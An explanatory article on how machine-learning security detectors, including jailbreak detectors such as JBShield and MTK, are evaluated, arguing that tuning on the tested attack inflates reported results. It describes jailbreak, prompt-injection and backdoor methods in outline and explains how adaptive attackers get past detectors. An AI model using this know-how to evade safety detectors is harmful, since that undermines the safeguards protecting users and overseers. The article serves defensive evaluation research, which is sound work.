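# Known-attack assumptions in defence evaluation: tuning a detector on the attacks it is tested against

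## What a detector does and what its maker has to choose

In machine-learning security, a detector is a rule that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have built detectors for manipulated images, for prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and for tampered training data. Every detector has settings that its maker must choose, including the threshold. Many researchers choose them using examples of the same attack they then test the detector on, which assumes that the defender already knows the attack.

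JBShield is one such detector. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reported an average detection accuracy of 0.95 across nine jailbreak attacks and five open-source language models. The detector reads the model's internal representation of a prompt and computes two similarity scores, one for harmful content and one for the features that turn a refusal into compliance. It flags the prompt if both scores reach their thresholds. The threshold for harmful content is set using harmful and benign prompts. The paper describes the jailbreak threshold as "calibrated using known jailbreaking and harmful inputs".

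For each attack, the researchers calibrated the detector on 30 randomly drawn jailbreak prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 benign ones, then tested it on prompts from the rest. The 0.95 therefore applies to a defender who already has a few dozen examples of an attack and wants to recognise more of the same. Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on one attack and tested on another, using one of the five models. Accuracy mostly stayed above 0.84, with weaker results for an attack called Puzzler.

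### The attacks

Detectors of this kind deal with four sorts of attack. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so slightly that it looks much the same to a person, but the classifier assigns it to a different class. A jailbreak disguises or extends a harmful request so that a language model complies with it. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play story, others translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, and others append a string of characters found by an optimisation algorithm.

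In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, distinguishes this from jailbreaking by the weakness exploited: a jailbreak tries to get around the model's safety mechanisms, whereas an injection relies on the model's inability to tell its user's instructions from untrusted data. To create a backdoor, an attacker poisons the training data, adding or altering examples so that the finished model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Some backdoor detectors therefore score training examples, whereas a jailbreak detector scores the prompts that users send.

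Each sort contains attack families, which are groups of attacks made by the same method, such as one optimisation algorithm or one prompt template. The nine attacks in the JBShield tests are nine families in this sense.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a detector gives ten inputs the scores 1 to 10. Five of the inputs are harmless and five are attacks, three from family A and two from family B.

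| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | attack B | attack B | attack A | attack A | harmless | attack A |

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags an input. The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of attack inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

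| Threshold | TPR, all attacks | TPR, family A | TPR, family B | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| 9 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |

Suppose a maker has the harmless inputs and family A but has never seen family B. Thresholds 4 and 6 perform equally well on those eight inputs, since both flag all of family A and one harmless input. If the maker chooses 6, the reported TPR will be 100%, but the detector will miss every attack from family B.

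A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack input scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The toy set contains 25 pairs of an attack and a harmless input, and the attack scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 84%. For family B alone it is 80%, even though the detector misses every attack in that family at a threshold of 6.

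The same thing happens with real detectors. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a jailbreak detector called MTK on twelve attack families, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On Llama-3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of suffix attacks but flagged only 0.2% of them. On Llama-2, the same family's scores were bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. An AUROC doesn't show how sharply the TPR can change near the threshold, and a single TPR shows little more.

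Accuracy, the measure in the JBShield headline, is the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets with equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts. On such a set accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless inputs left alone:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

On a balanced test set, a detector has an accuracy of 0.95 if its TPR is 95% and its FPR is 5%, but also if they are 100% and 10%, or 90% and 0%. For a service that handles 100,000 harmless prompts a day, those FPRs would produce 5,000, 10,000 and zero daily false alarms. The paper's results table also gives some rival detectors an accuracy of 0.00 on certain attacks. A detector that flagged nothing would score 0.50 on a balanced set, so those entries look more like TPRs.

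Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim and, where a detector is in use, escape it. It is not just one minus the TPR, because a prompt can escape the detector and still get nothing useful out of the model. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and found that only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. They therefore treat their TPRs as the share of attack prompts flagged, and make no claim about harm prevented.

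### The data behind a detector

A detector's decision on each input depends on two sets of data. Reference data are the stored examples that the detector compares an input with to score it. Calibration data are the inputs whose scores the maker uses to set the threshold. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector flags an input x when s(x; R) > τ, where s is the score, R the reference data and τ the threshold. MTK, for instance, compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 others, half benign and half malicious. Changing the bank changes the scores of harmless inputs too, so the maker has to set the threshold again. JBShield uses the same 90 prompts as both reference and calibration data.

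A detector's maker can use attack examples at both points, at only one, or at neither. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes setting thresholds at the highest values seen among safe validation inputs, a step that uses no attack examples.

Reference and calibration data fit within machine learning's general division of data into training, validation and test data. Developers use training data to fit a model's parameters. They use validation data to choose between versions of the model, for example which layer of a network to read or where to put the threshold. Calibration data are a kind of validation data. Test data are for measuring the finished model and should not influence any choice.

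Validation deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a researcher can train a detector on clean data alone, describe it as needing no attack examples, and then choose its settings by how well each version catches a particular attack. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) pointed out that the attack is then no longer unknown and the method has become supervised. A known attack is therefore one whose examples helped to choose any part of the detector. A held-out attack is a family that the maker kept out of every tuning step and used only for testing.

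Researchers usually pool their examples, shuffle them and split them at random into training and test data. This keeps any single prompt from appearing in both sets, but prompts from the same attack family still do, so the test attacks are not held out. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, divided one collection of 43,523 prompts in two ways. For the first, they split it at random into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. They checked that no text appeared twice, but all nine sources of prompts supplied examples to each part. For the second, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five.

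They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. On the random split, the best of their lightweight classifiers, which work from the frequency of words and character sequences, came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned language model. On the split by source, every lightweight classifier fell below 0.43. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, since attacks make up 97% of the second test set and 55% of the first. But the higher share of attacks should have raised F1, because precision can hardly be poor when so few prompts are harmless. An F1 below 0.43 therefore means that the classifiers missed most of the attacks. A more serious reservation is that AdvBench, one of the five sources, consists of plainly worded harmful requests, so part of the drop comes from a different kind of input and not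 just from unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, found a smaller gap with a larger collection of 18 data sets. The detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the data sets were mixed, and a pooled 0.912 when Fomin left each data set out of training in turn and tested on that one. Many of the data sets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can score well on a mixed split by recognising which data set a prompt came from. The AUROC was 0.997 on the study's ordinary "held-out test set", which contained new examples from data sets also used in training.

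Leaving an attack family out of training does not always worsen a detector's results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was excluded in turn from training and validation, the detector still flagged an average of 99.98% of the excluded family's prompts and raised no false alarms. It may have learned something that all such attacks share, or the four families may just be very alike. The averages do not show which explanation is right.

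### What the defender knows and what the attacker knows

All of this concerns what the defender knows about the attack. It is easily confused with what the attacker knows about the defence, which security papers discuss more often. A static attack is fixed and made without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to that detector. In either case, the defender may or may not have seen the attack method before, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table come from Miller and colleagues and from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of ten detectors for manipulated images.

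| | Static attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender tuned the detector on the attack method** | Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on images from one attack and tested them on new images from it | Carlini and Wagner attacked the same two designs with full knowledge of their parameters |
| **Defender did not tune on the attack method** | Miller and colleagues fitted a detector to clean images and tested it on three published attacks | Miller and colleagues attacked their detector with full knowledge of it and of the classifier |

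JBShield's 0.95 belongs in the top left cell, as do most results from a random split. In the top right cell, detection can fail completely. On images of handwritten digits, the two detectors caught at least 98% of the static attack, but the informed attacker got past them every time. The defender in this cell knows the attacker's original method but has no examples of that method adapted to the detector.

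Carlini and Wagner named three levels of attacker knowledge, and later papers have used these terms widely. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how it was trained, but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data, and so must practise on a substitute detector that the attacker trains. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. "Zero" refers only to knowledge of the detector, since even the zero-knowledge attacker in these experiments knows the image classifier in full.

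Readers can't tell from any of the three names what the defender knew. The two detectors in the top row were trained on the attack before their zero-knowledge test, while the detector of Miller and colleagues was not, yet the label "zero-knowledge attacker" would be accurate in both papers. Miller and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of a system, while Fomin uses it for a defender who can read the language model's activations. In neither case can readers tell from the term whether the maker had examples of the attack when choosing the settings.

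## Finding where knowledge of the attack enters a detector

A reader can find out how much a detector's maker knew about the attack by listing every choice the maker had to make and the data used to make it. The maker may have used harmless data, examples of the attack used in the test, examples of some other attack, the test set itself, or no data because the value was fixed in advance. These details are usually scattered across a paper's method section, experimental set-up and appendices, and sometimes appear only in the code. Some entries in the list will have to read "not stated".

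Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, two of which matter here. Data snooping means training a model with data that would not normally be available in practice. Biased parameter selection means letting the final settings depend on the test set, for instance by calibrating a threshold on it. The reviewers found data snooping in 73% of the papers. Biased parameter selection was harder to judge because some authors had not described how they tuned their systems. The papers covered subjects such as malware and network intrusion, so the 73% is not an estimate for jailbreak or adversarial-image detectors.

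Arp and colleagues recommend a separate validation set to prevent biased parameter selection. Like a random split, this keeps the test examples from influencing the detector's settings, but it doesn't ensure that the attack is new to the detector. An audit therefore has to check the data used to build the detector for any examples from the same attack family, not only for leaked test examples.

### The entry points

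Attack examples can influence a detector through eight kinds of choice.

| What the maker chose | How knowledge of the attack gets in |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The maker puts it where it best separates harmless inputs from attack examples, as with JBShield's jailbreak threshold |
| Learned weights | The maker trains a classifier, or a small model that combines several scores, on labelled attack examples |
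| Layer or feature | The maker tries several and keeps the one that separates the attack examples best; JBShield's makers do this for each attack family |
| Noise size and other settings | The maker searches a grid of values for the one that catches the most attack examples |
| Reference data | The stored examples include attacks, like half of the prompts in MTK's bank |
| Assumed share of attacks | The maker decides in advance how many training examples to discard as poisoned, which requires some idea of how many there are |
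| Number of detectors | The maker fits a separate detector to each attack and tests it on that attack only |
| Version reported | The maker runs several versions on the test set and reports the best |

The choice of layers and features is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the design. If a detector reads layer 20 of a language model, somebody picked that layer, probably after trying others. A setting described as a default is also easy to overlook, but it may come from an earlier paper whose authors tuned it on the attack now in the test.

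A defender with a separate detector for each attack also can't know which one to switch on, because they don't know which attack is coming. They could run all the detectors and flag an input whenever any one of them flags it, but this would cause more false alarms. Four detectors with an FPR of 5% each would together flag 18.5% of harmless inputs if their errors were independent, and up to 20% in the worst case. A results table with one tuned detector per column doesn't show these extra false alarms.

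Picking the best version on the test set inflates a result even when all the versions are equally good. If ten versions would each catch 80% of attacks in the long run, each version's TPR on a test with 100 attack examples will typically land about four percentage points above or below 80%. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten TPRs will average about 86%. The extra six points are due to chance, and a fresh test set would remove them.

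### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, presented a single method for detecting both adversarial images and images of an unfamiliar kind. It is a good worked example because they described their choices in detail and also tested the detector on attacks they had not tuned it on. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, described it as the new standard for detection with an already trained classifier.

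The method starts from such a classifier. For an image x, the network computes a list of numbers f(x), called features, and uses them to assign a class. Lee and colleagues assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is dense in the middle and thins out towards the edges. Every class c has its own centre μ_c, but all the clouds have the same shape. The researchers calculated each centre by averaging the features of the training images in that class. They described the shared shape with a covariance matrix Σ, calculated from how far the training images lie from their own class centres, and in which directions. The score is:

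M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

The part in square brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the centre of class c, with a minus sign in front, so taking the maximum selects the nearest class. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. An image 2 units from the centre on the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. An image only 0.5 units from the centre on the second has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25, so it looks much more abnormal.

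M is never above zero, and normal images score closest to it. Reversing the sign gives a detector that flags high scores.

Up to this point the method needs only the classifier's ordinary training images. Lee and colleagues then added two refinements. Before scoring an image, they shifted its pixels slightly in the direction that raises M, because this tended to pull normal and abnormal images further apart. The size of the shift, ε, is a setting, and they chose it from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. They also calculated a score M_ℓ at the end of every block of layers in the network and added the scores together with weights:

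final score = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L

The researchers found the weights α with logistic regression, which looks for the weighted sum that best separates two labelled groups, in the adversarial case attacked and normal images. They fitted it on a random 10% of the original test images, together with adversarial copies and copies with random noise added, and evaluated the detector on the other 90%. According to Kamoi and Kobayashi, who reused the original code's arrangement, the noisy copies counted as normal. Without them, the regression might have produced only a noise detector.

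The audit comes out as follows for the main adversarial-image results.

| Choice | What settled it | Attack examples involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Class centres and covariance | The classifier's training images | No |
| Layers to score | Fixed in advance: the end of every block | No |
| Layer weights α | Logistic regression on the 10% sample | Yes |
| Noise size ε | Cross-validation within the same sample | Yes |
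| Number of detectors | One regression for each attack, network and data set | Yes |
| Threshold | None needed, since the measure was AUROC | No |

The centres and covariance serve as a condensed form of reference data. The researchers fixed the layers in advance, but the weights in effect select among them, because a layer that doesn't help separate the two groups gets a weight near zero. Lee and colleagues mention this as an advantage. It also means that the attack examples determine which parts of the network the detector relies on.

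### Known and unknown attacks

Lee and colleagues tested the detector against four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image once, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that change in smaller steps. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that would move the image into another class, and CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses optimisation to find a small change that fools the classifier. In one set of experiments, they fitted the detector on the same attack they tested it against. In the other, they fitted it on FGSM alone and tested it against the other three, which they called unknown attacks.

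These are the AUROCs, in per cent, for a ResNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Attack | Tuned on the tested attack | Tuned on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 99.57 | 98.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91.57 | 78.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 95.84 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 96.90 | 96.38 |
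| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 85.26 | 81.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 91.77 | 90.96 |
| SVHN | BIM | 97.15 | 95.39 |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 95.73 | 72.20 |
| SVHN | CW | 92.15 | 86.73 |

The losses are very uneven. Detection of CW on CIFAR-10 hardly fell, while detection of DeepFool fell by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.5 on SVHN. On SVHN, the chance that the detector rates a random normal image as more suspicious than a random DeepFool image rose from about 4% to 28%. BIM is the least informative of the three tests because it repeats FGSM steps, so a detector tuned on FGSM has already been tuned on similar images. Even the results in the "unknown" column depend on the defender having examples of some attack.

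With a second network, a DenseNet, the largest loss was under two points, and the AUROC for CW on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 87.31 to 87.95. A researcher who had tested only DenseNet could reasonably have concluded that knowing the attack made almost no difference. Kamoi and Kobayashi reran the experiments and found the same pattern, including the fall for DeepFool on SVHN with ResNet, from 95.7 to 73.9.

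These comparisons used no threshold, and the classifier, the clean training images and the DeepFool attack were the same in both columns. Only the images used to fit the weights and choose the noise size differed, and this changed the AUROC by 23.5 points. Calculating an AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it does require the detector's scores, which depend on everything the maker learned from attack examples. A paper that reports only AUROC therefore needs the same audit as one that reports a TPR.

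Lee and colleagues ran the same comparison on an older detector, KD+PU, which also uses logistic regression. It combines kernel density (KD), which measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images in the same class, with predictive uncertainty (PU), which is based on the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. On DenseNet and CIFAR-10, KD+PU detected BIM with an AUROC of 96.80 when they fitted it on BIM and 3.10 when they fitted it on FGSM.

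An AUROC of 3.10, where guessing would give 50, means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong order, so the normal image gets a more suspicious score than the attacked one in about 97% of pairs. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 96.90, slightly better than the detector fitted on BIM itself. But a defender who had only FGSM examples would have no reason to reverse it, because the original order works on FGSM, with an AUROC of 85.96. With the threshold set at an FPR of 5%, an AUROC of 3.10 allows a TPR of at most 3.3%, so the detector would flag a larger share of normal images than of attacked ones.

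The weights fitted on FGSM evidently had the wrong sign for BIM. One likely reason is that a single FGSM step often leaves the classifier with low confidence, whereas many BIM steps can give it very high confidence in the wrong class, so a rule that treats low confidence as a sign of attack fails. Kamoi and Kobayashi similarly explain that confidence is a poor basis for detecting attacks because attacks directly manipulate it. The reversal also appeared with ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC fell from 82.28 to 16.16, but not on CIFAR-100, where KD+PU stayed above 65 on BIM with both networks.

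### Why the distance works

Lee and colleagues derived their score from the way a classifier assigns classes, and argued that an abnormal image should lie far from every class. Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted this explanation, partly because the assumption that all classes have the same shape is implausible. They rewrote the squared distance as a sum over the principal components of the features, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them:

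squared distance = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N

Here y_i is the image's deviation along direction i and λ_i is the variance of the training data in that direction. Dividing by a small λ_i makes even a slight deviation count heavily.

They then split the 512 directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups. The nine with the most variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 low-variance directions were better at detecting unfamiliar images from SVHN, with an AUROC of 94.05, against 88.09 for the top nine and 93.92 for all 512. A simplified score that ignores classes and measures the distance from one overall centre also reached 93.92. So the detector mostly picks up small deviations in directions that the classifier barely uses.

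The simplified score helps locate where knowledge of the attack enters the detector. It has no class centres but keeps the regression and the noise setting, and its performance dropped just as much when the attack was unfamiliar. With ResNet on SVHN, its AUROC for DeepFool fell from 95.2 to 70.2. The class centres therefore did not cause the original detector's drop, which again points to the parts fitted on attack examples.

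### Harmless but unfamiliar images

The same problem arises without an attacker. An input is called out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than a model's training data. An example is a photograph of a bedroom given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A detector for such images has to handle inputs its maker didn't foresee, but many makers have tuned their detectors on samples of the same images used in the test.

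*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, an early case of a detector tuned on images from the same sets it was tested on. ODIN flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. To widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, it divides the network's outputs by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, and it shifts the pixels by a small amount ε that raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues considered ten values of T and 21 of ε, and chose a combination separately for each set of unfamiliar images. They held out 1,000 images from the set, kept the combination that missed the fewest of them while letting 95% of familiar images pass, and tested it on the rest of the set.

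They anticipated the objection and tested ODIN on different sets from the ones they tuned it on. With DenseNet and CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets led to identical results, and they concluded that the choice "appears to be unimportant". The exception was a set of cropped scenes from the LSUN collection, which raised the share of resized TinyImageNet images that ODIN missed from 7.5% to 14.9%. Both networks in this check were trained on CIFAR-10, and later results on a harder task were much worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned ODIN on house numbers for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on LSUN was 51.7, close to guessing, compared with 85.6 after tuning on LSUN itself.

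Lee and colleagues tuned their own detector in the same way, with 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set. Because a defender might not have such images, they repeated the experiments with the detector tuned on FGSM images instead. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of LSUN images detected fell from 90.9% to 56.6%, with 5% of familiar images wrongly flagged in both cases, and the AUROC fell from 98.2 to 82.3. The share of house numbers detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

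Lee and colleagues wrote that this way of tuning maintained the detector's performance. The detection rate changed by less than five points in 13 of their 18 combinations of network, familiar images and unfamiliar images, but it dropped by 20 points or more in the other five. Their claim to have beaten ODIN is better supported in the LSUN case, because their detection rate without any LSUN images (56.6%) is still higher than ODIN's with them (45.6%).

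One of the 18 combinations allows a rough estimate of how much each kind of knowledge helped. It paired a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with unfamiliar images of house numbers.

| Version of the Mahalanobis detector | House numbers detected at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only, nothing tuned | 54.5% | 93.9 |
| Both refinements, tuned on FGSM images | 75.8% | 95.5 |
| Both refinements, tuned on house numbers | 96.4% | 99.1 |

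The refinements add layers as well as knowledge of the attack, so the whole 42-point rise can't be attributed to tuning. But the last 20.6 points come entirely from having the right tuning images. The same step raises AUROC by only 3.6 points, which is easy to dismiss as minor.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) pointed out in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* that using FGSM images as stand-ins still requires someone to decide how strongly to alter them, and that Lee and colleagues did not discuss how to do so. Tuning on real images can also give worse results than tuning on FGSM images. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the Mahalanobis detector on house numbers for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, its AUROC on LSUN was 43.4, compared with 82.3 when Lee and colleagues tuned it on FGSM. With TinyImageNet as the tuning set, it was 98.4.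 TinyImageNet and LSUN are both collections of natural photographs shrunk to the same size, so a defender who tunes on one has a good idea of the other.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed a test with three data sets, so that the unfamiliar images used for tuning differ from those used for testing. Detectors are still normally tuned on unfamiliar images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, can change with the tuning set. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the benchmark's tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of its test sets.

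Mondal and colleagues compared three substitutes for outside images in tuning detectors: random noise, FGSM images, and classes left out of the classifier's own training data. To test the third, they trained copies of the classifier without certain classes and treated those classes as unfamiliar. The choice of substitute mattered most for detectors with many settings. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, PLF, a detector with seven settings, had an AUROC on handwritten digits of 51.8 after tuning on noise, 76.6 after tuning on FGSM images and 78.7 after tuning on left-out classes. A nearest-neighbour detector with one setting stayed at about 83 with all three substitutes.

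A single setting can still matter a lot. With a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, the same nearest-neighbour detector scored 63.8 on a set of nature photographs after tuning on noise and 86.4 after tuning on FGSM images. It scored 86.0 after tuning on the left-out classes, which required no attack examples or outside images.

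## Why authors assume the attack is known, and when that is reasonable

Researchers can have good reasons to tune a detector on the attack they test it against. Some concern how research is done and apply even if no real attacker behaves like the one in the test. Others depend on claims about real attackers and defenders that may be true for only some services.

### Reasons from research practice

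A new detector usually starts from a guess that attacks leave some trace, for instance in a model's internal representations. Trying it on a known attack is an easy way to find out whether the guess is worth pursuing. If the detector fails even with examples of the attack, it is unlikely to do better without them. A success is less informative, because it shows only that the two groups of inputs differ somehow. The difference may be specific to that attack or come from the data collection, as in Fomin's mixed split.

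Authors also assume a known attack because a classifier that separates attacks from harmless inputs normally needs examples of both for training. But the attack examples don't have to come from the family used in the test, as Lee and colleagues showed by tuning on FGSM alone. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one month of jailbreaks and tested it on those from the next nine months.

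Researchers also want to compare a new detector with older ones, so they need to test them all the same way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers now commonly reuse fixed sets of published jailbreak and injection prompts. A shared protocol makes results comparable, but it is fair only if it helps every detector equally, and the rankings that Mondal and colleagues examined changed with the tuning set. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the old protocol for the comparison and reporting results on a held-out attack alongside it.

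### Attack papers and defence papers

When researchers propose a new attack, it is cautious to assume that the defender can train on examples of it. If the attack still works, their result is stronger, because a real defender would probably know less. The same assumption favours researchers who propose a detector, because it makes their task easier.

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, used the known-attack assumption cautiously. They tested defences against backdoored image classifiers, including Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the network to ignore it. In several tests they gave Neural Cleanse the class the attacker wanted the network to output, which a real defender would not know. One backdoor responded only when an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. Even with the extra information, the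 attack succeeded 99.8% of the time after retraining, which is strong evidence against the defence. With the same help, Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of a different backdoor from 100% to 4.8%, but that doesn't show that it would work without the help.

Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in ordinary files such as photographs, has dealt with this problem for longer. The hiding algorithm corresponds to the attack. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues, 2015) uses what steganalysis researchers call the "clairvoyant scenario", in which the analyst knows the hiding algorithm and the size of the message, and has images of the same type as the sender's. Pibre and colleagues describe this as the scenario for analysing the security of a hiding algorithm in the laboratory.

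It is reasonable to assume the analyst knows the hiding method when testing how secure that method is. Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, requires a system to remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. *Steganography Security* (2018) applies the principle to hidden messages. If a well-informed analyst still can't tell which images contain a message, a less informed one probably can't either.

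Concentrating on one algorithm can also be more practical. *Generative Steganography with Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2017) notes that detectors aimed at a specific algorithm are often more feasible than universal ones because they can exploit that algorithm's weaknesses.

But Pibre and colleagues used the clairvoyant scenario to promote a detector. They reported that their neural network reduced classification error by more than 16% compared with the best existing method. They also had the sender reuse one key for every image, which they acknowledged weakens the hiding algorithm. They found that the network performed well on images from different cameras, but they tested it with the same hiding algorithm and message size used in training.

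*Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* (2016) objected to this use of the scenario, arguing that designers who assume a large message of known size make the game "totally unfair in their own advantage". The study tested detectors on three hiding algorithms, with message sizes different from the one used in training. The detectors achieved acceptable separation for only one algorithm, and only after training on large messages.

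Kerckhoffs' principle is to assume that the opponent knows the system whose security is in question. The opponent is the analyst in a paper about a hiding algorithm, but the attacker in a paper about a jailbreak detector. Nasr and colleagues invoke the principle for attackers who know the defence. The principle doesn't justify assuming that the defender knows the attack.

### The order of moves

We can also describe who knows what in terms of who chooses first. Suppose a defender has two detectors with the same FPR, and an attacker has two attacks. The table gives each detector's TPR against each attack.

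| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Detector 2 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Better detector for each attack | 95% | 70% | 70% |

A defender who sees the attack before choosing a detector will use detector 1 against A and detector 2 against B. The attacker then does better with B, so the defender is sure of catching at least 70%. A defender who must commit first, and whose choice the attacker can see, should pick detector 2 and is sure of catching at least 60%.

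The defender can improve on 60% by choosing at random for each input, provided the attacker can't see the outcome of the draw. If the defender uses detector 1 with probability p, the TPRs are:

attack A: 95p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 35p

attack B: 40p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 30p

Raising p helps against A and hurts against B, so the worst case is best when the two are equal. This happens at p = 2/13, where both are about 65.4%.

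Authors who tune on attack A will present detector 1, test it on attack A and report 95%. Even a defender who sees the attack before choosing a detector is guaranteed only 70%. A reader who installs detector 1 because of the 95% figure is guaranteed only 40%, since the attacker can switch to attack B.

The general rule is an inequality. Let v(d, a) be the TPR of detector d on attack a. Then:

max over d of [min over a of v(d, a)] ≤ min over a of [max over d of v(d, a)]

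The left side is what a defender who commits first can guarantee, and the right side is what a defender who sees the attack first can guarantee. The inequality holds because, for any detector d′ and any attack a′, the worst result of d′ across all attacks is at most v(d′, a′), and the best result of any detector on a′ is at least v(d′, a′). This is true for every pair, including the detector with the highest worst result, which gives the left side, and the attack with the lowest best result, which gives the right side.

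In the example, the inequality is 60 ≤ 70. If the attacker and defender can both choose at random, the two values both equal 65.4%, because the attacker can hold the defender to that figure by using A with probability 6/13. Whichever single known attack the researchers pick, the best detector's result on it is at least the right side of the inequality.

Veldanda and Garg suggest looking for an equilibrium of this kind between attack and defence settings. In practice nobody can list every attack, so the lowest TPR over the attacks researchers tested is only an upper limit on the worst-case TPR.

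### Attackers who reuse public prompts

The 95% would be the right figure if every attacker used attack A. This may be nearly true for chatbots, because people share jailbreak prompts online and others copy them. Piet and colleagues designed their study around such users. They assumed that attackers use human-written prompts, that the same prompt works for many harmful requests, and that nobody adapts a prompt to the detector. They reasoned that optimisation attacks take more resources and expertise, and that a prompt that works for only one request is not worth sharing.

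Their data set covers ten months of 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A fixed detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Old examples therefore remained useful for months against the attackers in this data set.

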